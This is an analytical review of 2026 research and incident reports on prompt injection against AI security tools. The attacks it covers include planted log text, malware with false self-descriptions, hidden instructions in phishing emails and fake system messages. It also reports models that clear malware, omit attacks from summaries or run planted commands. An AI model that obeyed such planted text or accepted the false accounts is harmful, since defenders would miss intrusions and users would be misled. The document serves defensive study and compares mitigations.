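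In the importer's case, the summary might correctly mention a product search at 2:14 a.m. from an address the shop had not seen before, but leave out the database command. A monitor that checked for the word "benign" would find nothing. Someone would have to compare the summary with the log entry to notice the omission, and the summary was supposed to make that comparison unnecessary.

The paper's own sample does not fit this account. For a SQL injection entry with an imitated structure, GPT-4o-mini wrote, "The log entry shows routine application traffic and has been classified as benign." Yet the table for summaries shows no benign labels for the imitated structure at any of the four levels of defence. Pandey and Bhujang do not explain the discrepancy. Their scoring may have counted "benign" only when it appeared in a set format, and ignored it in ordinary prose. If so, a simple text search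 for the word would catch some of the summaries they expect a monitor to miss. The search would still miss summaries that only leave out the attack. They do not divide the 96% among the three forms of distortion, so the number of summaries of each kind is unknown.

Another fault in the sample sentence is that "has been classified" leaves out who did the classifying. The intruder had written the benign classification into the web address, and the model repeated it as fact. An analyst reading the summary would probably assume that the tool or a colleague had made the decision.

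### Marking, filtering and fixed output forms

Pandey and Bhujang tried three defences. The first put tags around every field and told the model the contents were untrusted data. The second added a filter that replaced suspicious keywords before the model saw them. The third kept the tags and the instruction, dropped the filter, and restricted the output to a fixed form, such as a verdict from a short list or one of several prepared sentences.

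The attacks' average success rate across all tasks and kinds of text fell from 26.6% without defences to 17.3% with marking, 13.2% with the filter and 11.8% with fixed forms. These averages include the two kinds of order, which rarely or never worked even without defences. For false authority and imitated structure alone, the two best defences cut the average roughly in half, from about 50% to 24% with fixed forms and 23% with the filter.

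| Defence | False authority: benign verdicts | False authority: distorted summaries | Imitated structure: benign verdicts | Imitated structure: distorted summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 49% | 17% | 96% |
| Marking | 15% | 44% | 17% | 75% |
| Marking and filter | 22% | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Marking and fixed form | 33% | 24% | 16% | 38% |

With 120 entries per cell, the margin of error is about 7 to 9 percentage points, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. The drop in the last column when the filter was added is too large for that, but Pandey and Bhujang chose both the inserted text and the filter's keywords. The filter might be less effective against an intruder who avoided those keywords.

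Even with fixed forms, the imitated structure distorted 38% of summaries, about 46 of 120. A fixed form prevents the model from repeating the intruder's sentence or passing on a false telephone number, but it doesn't change how the model reads the entry. If the model mistakes the inserted text for an official benign verdict that follows the entry, it will choose the most reassuring permitted sentence. The analyst then receives a standard phrase, without any odd wording that might have revealed the manipulation.

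One result in the table is hard to explain. Under false authority, benign verdicts rose from 15% with marking to 33% when the fixed form was added. Pandey and Bhujang attribute the rise to the restriction to two verdicts, although their description of the defence lists three. They also say they applied the restriction after the model had answered, in which case it could not have changed the model's judgement. Part of the rise may come from the step that converted unclear answers into a permitted verdict.

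Fixed forms did much better in another experiment. In *The Dark Side of Autonomy*, a 2026 talk at the Black Hat Asia security conference, Nakajima tested agents that investigate a compromised Windows computer. To make the agents report no threat, he hid text in a scheduled task, an entry that tells the computer to run a program at set times. With a strict output form, the attack failed in all 50 trials on each of three models and succeeded in 6 of 50 on gpt-oss-120B. With looser requests, it succeeded in up to 100% of trials.

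Nakajima put the form in the prompt, so the model had instructions to list reasons and name suspicious tasks while it was analysing the evidence. That may protect the judgement better than trimming a finished answer. But his strict prompt also divided the investigation into steps, unlike his most casual one, so the form may not explain all of the difference in results. The form also had no place for the particular all-clear sentence requested in the hidden text. The slides do not define success, so it is unclear how they counted a form wrongly filled in as "not suspicious".

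Commercial filters have trouble with logs for a different reason. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) planted 32 instructions in realistic cloud logs and error reports. Microsoft's filter flagged one and Google's flagged none, although both caught the same instructions without the surrounding log. According to Shah, the filters missed them because timestamps and service names make the text look like routine operations.

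False accounts get past such filters because they contain no instruction. In *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence*, Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues (2026) give the example of DataSentinel, a detector that flags only text that can hijack a test instruction. They add that false claims do not always work, citing an experiment by Thornton in which planted comments claiming that code had already passed an audit did not significantly change the verdicts of eight code-review models.

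### One entry or a hundred

The 96% comes from summaries of individual entries, where the inserted text made up much of what the model read. Analysts usually ask about many entries at once. Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* describes 2,250 runs of a log summariser on five small open models. The attacker hid text in a user agent to try to make the summariser pass on a false contact address.

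The attack succeeded in 16.1% of all runs, but the rate depended heavily on the number of entries. With ten entries, one of them carrying the text, it succeeded in 60.4% of runs. With fifty, the search software passed the planted entry to the model every time, but the attack never worked. With a hundred, the software never retrieved the planted entry, so those runs did not test whether the model would follow it. Repeating the text across several entries did not help the attacker much, and in the ten-entry test it lowered the success rate to 13.6%.

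This is less reassuring about omissions than about false advice. Getting an address into the summary requires the model to pick up the planted entry, but an intruder who wants to stay out of the summary is better off if nothing retrieves the entry. A summary of a hundred entries leaves most of them out anyway, so one more omission would look normal. Small batches are also common, since an analyst who is already suspicious narrows the search to a few entries, and a small company may not have many.

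### Larger tests and a working pipeline

Two more projects from the summer of 2026 go beyond a single model reading one log entry at a time. In *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026) built a larger benchmark and tested three production models. Seymour's *Poisoning the SOC*, a Salesforce poster at the DEF CON 34 security conference, traced attackers' text through a real company's systems.

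| | Pandey and Bhujang | Karanjai and colleagues | Seymour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4o-mini | Three production models | Agents built on a company's log store |
| Data | 200 synthetic entries per condition | 12,847 entries, 2,569 of them adversarial | Log fields that survive collection in a real pipeline |
| Effects | Benign verdicts, distorted summaries, unsafe recommendations | Hidden activity, false alarms, leaked information, hijacked output | Suppressed detections, decoy investigations, blocked analysis, misuse of the agent's tools |
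| Success without defences | 26.6% on average, 96% at most | 83.4% on average, 88.2% at most | No rates in the published abstract |
| Defences | 11.8% left on average with fixed forms | 8.4% left after filtering, a hardened prompt and output checks | A comparison of defences that hold up with those that only appear to |

The averages of 26.6% and 83.4% do not show that production models are three times as easy to fool. Half of the kinds of text in Pandey and Bhujang's 26.6% average hardly worked on any task. Karanjai and colleagues pooled results for four aims, only one of which was to conceal activity, so their 83.4% is not a rate of omission.

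Karanjai and colleagues' defences look stronger than Pandey and Bhujang's, perhaps partly because they filtered the input and checked the output in the same system. Pandey and Bhujang never used their filter and fixed forms together. Karanjai and colleagues also got around filters that examine one entry at a time by splitting the attack text across several entries. Each fragment looked harmless, but the model read them all together. This attack succeeded 76.4% of the time.

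How much the remaining 8.4% matters depends on what the attacker wants. Suppose an intruder sends 20 requests, each with an independent 8.4% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.916^20, or about 83%. One success may be enough to plant a false instruction in a summary, but hiding all 20 requests would require every attempt to succeed, which is practically impossible at that rate. Real attempts aren't independent, because the same wording tends to work or fail repeatedly on the same model, so these figures only give the two extremes.

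Software between the server and the assistant may shorten, rename or discard a field. Pandey and Bhujang acknowledge that this could help or hinder an attack on real logs. Seymour examined this step, which the other two projects leave out. He first catalogued the attacker-controlled fields that reached the log store, then tested whether text in each one affected the agents that read the store.

All three projects treat ordinary logging as the attacker's way in, and all three count other effects besides changed verdicts as harm. The two with published rates also agree that defences reduce the attacks without stopping them. *The Weight of Evidence* is a second poster from the same conference, by Wilson of Microsoft. Wilson altered one piece of evidence per trial and found that a single attacker-controlled field can change an agent's verdict while its reasoning remains coherent, so an analyst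 would not catch the change by looking for confused or contradictory reasoning. Wilson therefore recommends monitoring alerts that an agent closes silently before those it escalates.

### Do newer models change the picture?

Newer models resist direct orders well, although these were once the main form of attack. Pandey and Bhujang built a simple simulator from the results of earlier research, and it predicted that direct orders would get 92% of malicious entries classified as benign. The actual rate for GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024, was zero. Earlier results did not hold for this model, so rates measured on it may not hold for its successors either.

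Shah compared eight models in April 2026, using agents that could run commands to fix problems. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B ran the planted command in 86.2% of trials, GPT-4o in 52.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. When the agents were told only to investigate and report, Llama still ran it in 30% of trials, while the other models almost never did. Shah scored only the commands, not the text of the reports, so a model that recommended the planted command to the analyst but refused to run it would have counted as resisting the attack.

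Detecting the attack did not always stop it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected planted text in 115 of 160 trials, but in 31 trials it ran commands other than the planted one that Shah classed as dangerous. It ran no such commands in 50 trials on clean logs, so the planted text probably had some effect. Claude Opus 4.6 detected planted text more often, in 128 trials, but ran the planted command word for word in 8.8% of all its trials.

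*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) provides the best evidence on a current model. Canale simulated the logs of a large technology company and had two Google models, Gemini 4 and the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, decide which alerts analysts should see. The prompt told both models to treat every field as untrusted data. Fixed text that resembled an instruction caused Flash-Lite to close one case but did not cause Gemini 4 to close any.

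Canale then let an attacking model write false accounts and revise them after seeing each verdict. The successful ones described the activity as something harmless, such as authorised maintenance or a routine check. Flash-Lite closed 22% of the targeted attacks after one attempt and 56% within eight. Gemini 4, the newer and larger model, was harder to deceive. It closed 17%, about 4 attacks in 24, after one attempt, and three more attempts did not raise that figure. Telling a model to treat the fields as data does not prevent this, because a false account can mislead a model that reads it only as data.

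Canale also measured a baseline with no planted text, which Pandey and Bhujang lack. In that baseline, Gemini 4 removed about 90% of false alarms but closed every alert for 12 of the 39 attacks that earlier stages had detected. Gemini 4 had to list the events it used for each answer, and every event it listed was in the evidence, so checking that the cited events existed would not have caught any of the wrong closures. These are one author's results from a simulation, and they concern closed alerts, so they do not show whether Gemini 4 would mention the attack if an analyst asked it for a summary.

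The attacker did worse when the model had less authority. In the system Canale recommends, fixed rules send the most serious alerts straight to analysts, and evidence is linked so that one attack raises alerts on several accounts or machines. The attacking model targeted seven attacks in this system. Gemini 4 closed the targeted alert twice, but each time another alert about the same attack remained, based on records the attacker could not write to. Even without an attacker's text, the model closed every alert for four attacks in three new simulations.

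## Malicious programs that describe themselves as legitimate software

An attacker can give a malicious program a whole false identity by adding text to its file that the program never uses, whereas a log entry has room for only a sentence or two of false explanation. In a September 2026 study, Choi and colleagues tested how far such text could change a model's conclusion. They left the suspicious evidence visible and used the text to give it an innocent explanation.

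Suppose a clerk at the furniture importer has downloaded a program that records keystrokes, captures the screen and starts whenever the computer does. Most of the file is machine code, but it also names the operating-system functions it uses, which analysis software can list without running the program. The list does not settle what the program is for, because many security products that watch a company's computers for intruders need the same functions as a thief's keystroke recorder. The malware writer can exploit this overlap by adding text that presents the file as part of such a product. This approach is subtler than the orders and forged system messages used in the real samples Skynet and Gaslight.

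### How three models judged the same files

Choi and colleagues took 50 malicious Windows programs from a public malware collection and added text to each that falsely described it as legitimate software, without changing the executable code. Ordinary software then extracted each file's details, imported functions and readable text. A language model read this material once and returned a verdict (malicious, suspicious, unknown or benign), a confidence between 0 and 1, and a short explanation.

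Before the attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro classified 35 of the 50 programs as malicious, and the main comparison uses only those 35. The table gives the verdicts after Choi and colleagues added the text. They published percentages and the average size of the downgrades, which together determine the individual counts.

| Model | Malicious | Suspicious | Unknown | Benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | 1 | 0 | 30 |
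| GPT-5.5 Pro | 10 | 22 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20 | 15 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro classified 30 of the 35 files as benign. GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 classified none as benign, but they gave verdicts other than malicious on 25 and 15 files, respectively. Gemini 2.5 Pro is older than the other two models, so the table does not show that one company's models are generally easier to deceive than another's.

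When Choi and colleagues replaced the false account with explicit orders to the model, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed none of its 35 verdicts to benign. In an earlier round with simpler versions of the text, a story that claimed only a harmless academic purpose produced 14 benign verdicts, and one that claimed the program was an authorised security test produced 18. A story that presented the suspicious functions as part of a security product's normal work produced 29. The verdicts apparently depended on how well the story explained the evidence, and not only on a claim of innocence.

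Confidence sometimes fell even when the verdict stayed the same. On files that a model called malicious both times, average confidence fell by 0.074 for GPT-5.5 Pro (10 files) and 0.019 for Claude Opus 4.7 (20 files), but did not fall for Gemini 2.5 Pro (4 files). GPT-5.5 Pro's confidence also fell by an average of 0.068 on 9 files it called suspicious both times. All three drops were statistically significant. A drop from 0.95 to 0.88, for example, could matter to a company that automatically isolates a computer when confidence exceeds 0.90, but a drop of 0.02 would rarely change anything. The models reported their own confidence, so the values may not match how likely they were to be right.

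The attack was weaker on 40 malicious Linux programs. Gemini 2.5 Pro called 16 benign and another 2 suspicious. GPT-5.5 Pro gave one non-malicious verdict and Claude Opus 4.7 gave three, but neither model called any file benign. Choi and colleagues attribute the difference to how well the story fit the evidence. Many of the Windows programs did things that security products also do, while the Linux ones looked more like the software that criminals use to take over routers and cameras. This explanation is reasonable, but the percentages for the two systems are not comparable, because the Linux figures cover all 40 files and Choi and colleagues do not say how the models judged those files before the attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro may have called some of the 16 benign even without it.

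The added material also affected Microsoft's conventional scanner, Windows Defender, although it does not interpret a program's description of itself. Defender detected 39 of the 50 original Windows programs but only 29 of those 39 after the change, probably because the other 10 no longer matched its patterns. It still detected at least 9 of the 30 files that Gemini 2.5 Pro called benign, so a team that compared the two tools would have had a reason to doubt Gemini's explanations of those files.

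### Counting from another model's starting point

The 25 and 15 non-malicious verdicts may not all be downgrades, as Choi and colleagues describe them. The researchers selected the 35 files by Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts and do not publish GPT-5.5 Pro's and Claude Opus 4.7's verdicts on the unmodified versions. If GPT-5.5 Pro classified an unmodified file as suspicious rather than malicious, that file would count as a success for the attacker even if the added text had no effect.

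The confidence results give part of the missing baseline. They include nine files that GPT-5.5 Pro called suspicious both before and after the attack, and one such file for Claude Opus 4.7. Excluding these files leaves at most 16 real downgrades for GPT-5.5 Pro and 14 for Claude Opus 4.7. The true numbers may be lower, because a model could have called some of the remaining files unknown or benign before the attack.

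This changes the result for GPT-5.5 Pro much more than for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 Pro called 10 files malicious both times. If it had also called the other 16 malicious at first, its own baseline would be 26 files, and the attack would have downgraded 16 of them, or 62%, instead of the published 71%. For Claude Opus 4.7, the same calculation gives 14 of 34, or 41%, instead of 43%. The 62% and 41% figures are upper limits.

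Even these limits depend on the assumption that the confidence results cover only the 35 files. The groups of 4, 10 and 20 files with unchanged malicious verdicts match the table above exactly, which supports this assumption. However, the results also include one file that Gemini 2.5 Pro called suspicious both before and after, and that file can't be one of the 35 because the model first called all of those malicious.

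Sava, Küchler and colleagues (2026) show in *TRIAGE-CPG* why each model needs its own baseline. They gave eight models the same 600 Windows programs, half of them malicious, using the same software and instructions. Nobody had planted a false description in the programs. Some models cleared most harmless files and sent few others for further analysis, while others flagged or escalated far more files, both harmless and malicious. The model with the best overall score called 65% of the malware malicious, 12% suspicious and 23% benign. A "suspicious" verdict can therefore reflect a model's usual caution as well as an attacker's influence.

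Verdicts also vary by chance. Sava and colleagues ran a small Gemini model three times on 200 programs, and the runs agreed on 91% of verdicts. Most disagreements were changes to or from "suspicious". At a similar rate, the verdicts on about 3 of Choi and colleagues' 35 files would change without any attack. Chance could explain a few of the milder changes, but not 30 benign verdicts.

How much a downgrade to "suspicious" matters depends on what the team does with suspicious files. Sava and colleagues count a malicious file as handled correctly if the model flags or escalates it, and a harmless file only if the model clears it. The score averages the two success rates. Their best model handled 77% of the malware correctly and cleared 94% of the harmless files, for a score of 0.855. A model that escalated everything would score 0.5, since it would handle all of the malware correctly but clear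 none of the harmless files.

On the malware half of that score, Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on all 35 modified files, GPT-5.5 Pro on at least 32 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on only 5. Choi and colleagues tested no harmless programs, so the other half can't be calculated, and a model could have avoided every benign verdict by distrusting everything it read. A downgrade to "suspicious" can delay the investigation, but a delay is still much safer than leaving the file out of the queue.

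### An orderly explanation built on a false premise

For the importer's keystroke recorder, a misled model might write that the program monitors the keyboard, captures the screen and starts automatically, and that all of this is normal for the security product it belongs to. The model has followed its instructions by examining the evidence, mentioning the worrying features and giving a reason for its verdict. The explanation's only error is that it treats the program's claimed identity as a fact. It may even be faithful, if that claim led the model to judge the program benign.

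One false premise can cancel good evidence. Suppose that 40% of malicious programs have all three features, compared with 1% of ordinary office programs and 40% of genuine security products. The features then favour malware over an office program by 40 to 1, but they don't help distinguish malware from a security product. If the model accepts a malicious file's claim to be a security product, it makes the second comparison and gives no weight to evidence that should have decided the case.

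The model should first judge how strong the claim is as evidence. A malware writer can easily copy a security company's name into a file, so finding the name there is weak evidence of who made it. A valid digital signature would be much stronger evidence, because creating one requires the company's private key. Choi and colleagues observed this kind of reasoning on the samples that Claude Opus 4.7 still called malicious. The model noted that legitimate products rarely contain text justifying themselves to analysts, and it checked whether the imported functions suited the product the file claimed to be. In small pilot tests, a story that contradicted other evidence in the file also backfired, because the model treated the mismatch as a sign of disguise.

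More detail can make a mistaken explanation harder to reject. If an explanation makes two accurate observations and one false claim about the program's identity, an analyst with time to check three statements will find the error. If the model adds seven more accurate observations, the same analyst, choosing three statements at random, has a 30% chance of checking the identity. Otherwise, every check succeeds, and the analyst apparently has good reason to trust the rest. Real analysts do not choose at random, but a list of technical features encourages them to look for those features in the file, where they will find them. Choi and colleagues did not show the explanations to analysts, so their study does not measure how often this happens.

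Models seem to have a related weakness. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked models to look for security flaws in source code, the human-readable form of a program, and gave them notes from an analysis tool. Some notes were true. Others listed a missing safety check as present, or an existing check as missing. A careful reader of the code could have refuted every false note.

The model deepseek-chat found 75% of 83 flawed functions (self-contained pieces of a program) when given true notes, but only 64% when given false assurances about the same operations. The assurances gave it no reason to search for a missing check. On 67 repaired functions, false alarms raised the share that the model correctly called safe from 67% to 79%, although they were meant to lower it. The alarms led the model to search for the supposedly missing check, which it found in the code.

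Liu and Gao express this difference as a single number:

A = [P(safe with false assurance) − P(safe with true notes)] − [P(flawed with false alarm) − P(flawed with true notes)]

P is the share of functions that receive the verdict. The first bracket covers the functions with flaws, and the second the repaired ones. For deepseek-chat, false assurances moved verdicts 0.11 towards their claim and false alarms moved them 0.12 away from theirs, so A is 0.11 − (−0.12) = 0.23. If the model followed both kinds of false note equally, A would be zero. A averaged 0.16 across seven other models (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.24).

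These models had some reason to trust the notes, which came from a tool they had been told to use. A model that examines malware has less reason to trust the program's description of itself. It may also be less likely to detect a false description, because extracted functions and text often contain nothing that would disprove the claimed identity.

This difference may explain why eight code-review models resisted planted audit claims, a result that seems to contradict Choi and colleagues. Thornton (2026), in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, placed the false claims in comments in 100 short pieces of flawed code. One model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found 91.9% of the flaws both with and without the comments. With them, it missed four flaws it had found before and found four it had missed.

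In Thornton's test the flaw was visible in the code, and code that allows SQL injection is unsafe no matter who approved it. But a keyboard-monitoring function can serve either theft or protection, so an invented purpose can change the model's verdict. Thornton's results are also limited because he wrote all the samples himself, gave each a single flaw, and counted a flaw as found whenever the reply contained one of a set of expected keywords. Still, the same model resisted false comments in one setting and accepted a false identity in another, which is good reason not to apply the 30 out of 35 result to every task in which a model reads an attacker's words.

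### What a warning could and could not prevent

Choi and colleagues also tried a defence on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They added a general warning to its instructions that the attacker controls the text and descriptive details in a file, and that the file's claims about itself need verification. The warning did not mention the kind of false stories they were using. They tested the model on the 35 modified files with and without the warning.

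| Verdict | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 4 | 13 |
| Suspicious or unknown | 2 | 7 |
| Benign | 29 | 15 |

The warning prevented 14 of the 29 benign verdicts and caused no new ones, a difference far too large to be due to chance. (The main comparison had 30 benign verdicts because it was a separate run.) Gemini 2.5 Pro still cleared 15 of the 35 malicious files (43%) after being told not to trust their descriptions of themselves.

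The warning may lead a model to call genuine security products suspicious. These products also contain text about their maker and purpose, and they do watch the keyboard or the screen, so a model that distrusts all such text may misjudge them. Choi and colleagues could not measure how often this would happen because their test included no harmless programs. They also tested the warning on only one model, the one that most needed it.

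Warnings have had mixed results in experiments with other tasks. When Thornton told models to treat comments as untrusted, the false comments made them miss 4 flaws they had otherwise caught, down from 14. Liu and Gao's best instruction raised accuracy under false assurances by 18 points on the data they had used to develop it, but the gain did not recur on new data.

Checking the notes in a separate call, before the main task, worked better. deepseek-chat first compared each note with the code, then saw the notes it had refuted, marked as refuted, when it made its final judgement. On 300 new pairs of flawed and repaired functions, this raised its accuracy by 12 points when the notes gave false assurances and did not lower it when the notes were true. A second model gained half as much, which could have been due to chance.

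### Verified facts and unverified claims

Choi and colleagues conclude that a tool should not rely on the model to determine which statements are true. The software that extracts evidence could compare a file's claimed maker with its digital signature, then label the claim for the model as verified, unverified or contradicted. For the importer's keystroke recorder, the model would receive the security company's name along with the finding that the company had not signed the file, instead of the name alone.

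A warning makes the model less likely to accept a claim but adds no information about whether the claim is true. With the warning, the model still had to reach a verdict from the same attacker-controlled text, and in 15 cases that verdict was wrong. A signature check adds a fact that the malware writer could not simply type into the file. Choi and colleagues did not build or test a system with such a check, so their evidence supports the need for one more than any particular design. An "unverified" label would not settle every case, since plenty of legitimate software has no signature.

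Deleting the attacker's text instead can make a model miss more flaws. In Thornton's experiment, removing every comment lowered the share of flaws that DeepSeek Chat found from 93% to 89%, which was also its rate on code without comments.

The separation has to cover where a claim came from as well as whether it is true. *When Binaries Talk Back* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examines what happens when several analysis programs read the same file. If a malware writer plants one misleading phrase in the file, each program may report it in its own format, which looks to the model like agreement between independent sources.

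Santos-Grueiro ran 16 specially written programs through three analysis tools and had two models each draft a report on every program, producing 32 drafts. A rule outside the model accepted a claim only if enough records supported it. When the rule counted every record separately, it accepted the planted false claim in all 32 drafts. When it counted records from the same origin only once, it rejected all the false claims and still accepted all 32 true claims used for comparison. The test shows how an explanation can cite three tools for a claim that rests on one sentence the attacker wrote. However, the programs were artificial, and the rule could group the records only because the defender had kept track of their origin.

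### When the attacker can read the explanation

Choi and colleagues assumed that an attacker could submit a file and see the tool's answer, but they fixed their text in advance and allowed one attempt per file. Their figures therefore don't reflect what an attacker might learn by trying again. In a separate study of source-code comments, also titled *ALIBI*, Wu and Nita-Rotaru (2026) found that an attacker who sees an explanation can learn from it which points a false account needs to address.

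From a bare verdict of "malicious", the writer of the keystroke recorder learns only that the attempt failed. If the explanation cites an unfamiliar server, the writer also learns that the next version of the story has to account for that server. In Canale's simulation, repeated attempts helped the attacking model against the smaller of two Google models but not against the larger one.

The risk depends on who receives the explanation. A phisher normally doesn't see what a company's email tool wrote about the message, but anyone can submit a file to a public scanning service and read the result, including the person who wrote the file. Such a service could show outsiders only the verdict and keep the full explanation for trusted analysts, but then honest users couldn't find out why their file looked dangerous. Hiding the explanation would also help less if the service runs on a commercial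 model, because the malware writer could privately give the same file to that model, ask what looks suspicious, and get a fair idea of what the hidden explanation contains.

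## Malware and emails found carrying text meant for AI analysts

Since early 2025, security companies have found text addressed to AI tools in real malware and phishing emails. The wording usually suggests why someone added it, but few of the published reports show whether it ever misled a tool.

### A copied comment and an unfinished program

Talos, the threat research group of the network company Cisco, has samples of malware carrying text meant for AI analysts that date back to January 2025. In *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, Fetterman (2026), who works for Talos, traces the practice to FRUITSHELL, a short script that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. Its developer put a two-line comment at the top telling AI models that the file needs no analysis and is a harmless arithmetic program, though it does no such arithmetic. The comment has no effect when the script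 runs, so its only use is to influence whoever reads the code.

Over the next 15 months, Talos found the same comment, word for word, in nine other scripts by at least four actors, who evidently thought it worth copying. Copying it took little effort, though, so its spread is poor evidence that it worked.

In early June 2025, an anonymous user in the Netherlands uploaded a program to VirusTotal that its author had named Skynet. *In the Wild* (Check Point Research, 2025) describes it as half finished. For example, it tried to read private files but printed their contents on the screen instead of sending them to the attacker. The author had also included an order for a language model to ignore its instructions, act as a calculator and reply with a set phrase meaning it had found no malware.

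Check Point gave the code to two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1. Both ignored the order in the code and continued the analysis. Check Point does not report repeated runs, and both models came from one company, so the test shows only that the order failed in this setup. The researchers speculated that the motive was practical interest, curiosity or a personal statement.

If the instruction had worked, the analyst would have received an all-clear with no explanation. A person might have found that odd, but a program searching the reply for a verdict would probably have accepted it.

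### A false warning in Gemini's summary

In July 2025 a researcher showed that an attacker could use a model's summary of an email to deceive the recipient. The researcher had reported the flaw to 0DIN, a Mozilla programme that pays people for finding weaknesses in AI products. *Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025) explains how the attack worked.

An attacker hid an instruction in an email by setting it in white on a white background or in letters of zero size. The recipient saw only blank space, but Google's Gemini received the hidden text with the rest of the message. The attacker had written the instruction as if it came from an administrator. When the recipient clicked the button to summarize the email, Gemini repeated the attacker's warning word for word, saying that the recipient's password had been compromised and giving a telephone number to call.

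The attacker used the distorted summary itself as the lure. The warning that asked the recipient to call the attacker appeared only there, so the visible email could be harmless, with no link or attachment for a filter to examine. The recipient might have distrusted such a warning from a stranger, but this one seemed to come from Google.

Startup Daily's *Scammers can now use Google Gemini for phishing as pretend AI* reports that a journalist later reproduced the attack and got Gemini to include a link to a working phishing site. Figueroa rated the social impact as moderate. An attacker could send the email to many people, but each of them would have to ask for a summary and then follow its advice.

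Google said that it had seen no sign of the technique in real attacks, as Android Central's *Turns out Gmail's AI email summaries aren't as secure as we thought* reported. When journalists asked about defences, a spokesperson referred them to a post from the previous month, Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025). Besides training Gemini to resist malicious instructions, Google described five measures:

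- separate models that look for malicious instructions in emails and files
- reminders in the prompt to do what the user asked and ignore orders in the content
- removal of suspicious links from the output
- a request for confirmation before risky actions
- a notice to the user when one of the defences has stopped an attack

Removing links does not stop an attack that uses a telephone number, and the confirmation step applies to actions such as deleting calendar events, not to text in a summary. Stopping the original demonstration therefore depended mainly on Gemini or one of the other models detecting the hidden instruction. According to the post, Google was still rolling out the models that detect such instructions.

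Gavish (2026), a member of Google's AI security team, writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that a company cannot solve indirect prompt injection once and move on. Google now collects new attacks, generates variants of them and retrains its defences on the results. Gavish says this has reduced the success rate of attacks but gives no figures.

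### Phishing emails written for two readers

In August 2025, attackers sent emails that imitated Gmail and warned recipients that their passwords were about to expire. Cyber Security News' *New Gmail Phishing Attack Uses AI Prompt Injection to Evade Detection* reports that a researcher named Anurag found hidden text for AI tools in the message. The attackers had put it in the plain-text copy that many emails include alongside the formatted version recipients normally see.

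Bhardwaj (2025), in *promptbait*, interprets the email's text as an attempt to draw a model into long reasoning so that it would not label the email phishing. Apostol (2025), in *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection in Email Phishing*, more cautiously calls it a "possible" prompt injection. Both interpret the text, which cannot show how a real scanner responded.

The purpose was clearer in a fake Booking.com invoice emailed on 6 September 2025. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes the email, based on an analysis by the email security company StrongestLayer. The attacker hid irrelevant comments in several languages, probably to confuse scanners that check an email's language. The attacker also told the model to label the email benign and supplied a short assessment to go with the label, describing a routine, low-risk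 invoice from a business partner.

The attacker had therefore written the explanation as well as the verdict. If a model had copied both, the analyst would have received a plausible paragraph with no sign that the attacker had written it.

The invoice's attachment exploited a Windows flaw from 2022 and downloaded a second file, which contained another prompt injection. The attacker seems to have expected one AI tool to read the email and another to examine the malware. SC Media says the attack used prompt injection to bypass AI scanners, but doesn't name any scanner it bypassed. StrongestLayer's technology chief told the outlet that security tools filter their input more thoroughly than general chatbots but are vulnerable to the same kinds of attack. The article reports no test of this email.

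### Filler text and forged browser data

By spring 2026, attackers were also hiding text that contained neither an order nor a claim about the email. In May, the email protection company Sublime Security published two examples in Bertiger and Wescott's *Prompt injection attacks don't look like what you're seeing in social media*. One was a fake cloud storage notice in which the attacker had hidden a long passage from a genuine Adidas newsletter. The other was a fake health insurance announcement with a hidden passage from a romance novel.

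The apparent aim was to make the email as a whole look more like legitimate mail. If a phishing message has 100 words and the attacker adds 300 from a newsletter, three quarters of the text the model reads is harmless. Bertiger and Wescott think enough filler could change a verdict from suspicious to benign if the other evidence against the email is weak.

Sublime's system flagged both messages as malicious. For the insurance email, its AI analyst explained that the sender had added irrelevant stories to evade spam filters. It was right about this, and a human analyst could check by displaying the hidden text. Sublime does not report a run without the stories, so it is unclear how much they contributed to the verdict.

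Scholten and Filar (2026), in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, describe a case from Sublime in which an email imitated a shared document. Clicking it led through a series of redirects to a page that stole passwords. Below a large blank space, the attacker had added text that resembled a web browser's data about its open tabs, written partly in the first person as if an AI assistant were describing its own work. The text ended with a promise to ignore any embedded instructions.

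Scholten and Filar believe the attacker wanted the model to mistake this text for its own reasoning and overlook the phishing link. They also suggest that the forged data could have identified the phishing kit or passed information to a later page. But the text contains no request for a benign verdict, and its promise to ignore embedded instructions might make a model that adopted it harder to manipulate. The attacker could also have pasted the text in by accident after using an AI assistant to write the email. It did not stop Sublime's AI analyst from flagging the message as malicious.

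### Programs that try to stop the analysis

On 22 May 2026, somebody uploaded a Mac program to VirusTotal. The program steals browser data and saved passwords and lets its operator run commands on the computer. *macOS.Gaslight* (2026), by the security company SentinelOne's research group SentinelLABS, describes 38 fake system messages inside the program. The group chose the name Gaslight because the messages are meant to make a model doubt what is happening around it.

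Some of the messages report an expired access token, a lack of memory, a full disk or repeated failures. Others contain invented security warnings. They appear between markers resembling those that a triage tool might use to separate its own instructions from a file's contents. A model that mistook the messages for real ones could conclude that its session had broken down and stop, shorten or refuse the analysis. SentinelLABS believes this was the aim. Unlike Skynet, Gaslight contains no request for a benign verdict. Its messages are closer to a false account, but of the tool's condition rather than the file's purpose.

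SentinelLABS attributes the program with high confidence to a group of Mac attacks aligned with North Korea. Apple's built-in scanner places the program in a malware family that SentinelLABS associates with North Korea, and a related program matches Apple's rule for a second such family. The attribution doesn't show whether the messages worked.

SentinelLABS examined the program without running it and does not report testing the messages on a model. VirusTotal's conventional engines still did not detect the program in late June. This is not evidence that the messages worked, because such engines, like Windows Defender, do not interpret the meaning of text in a file.

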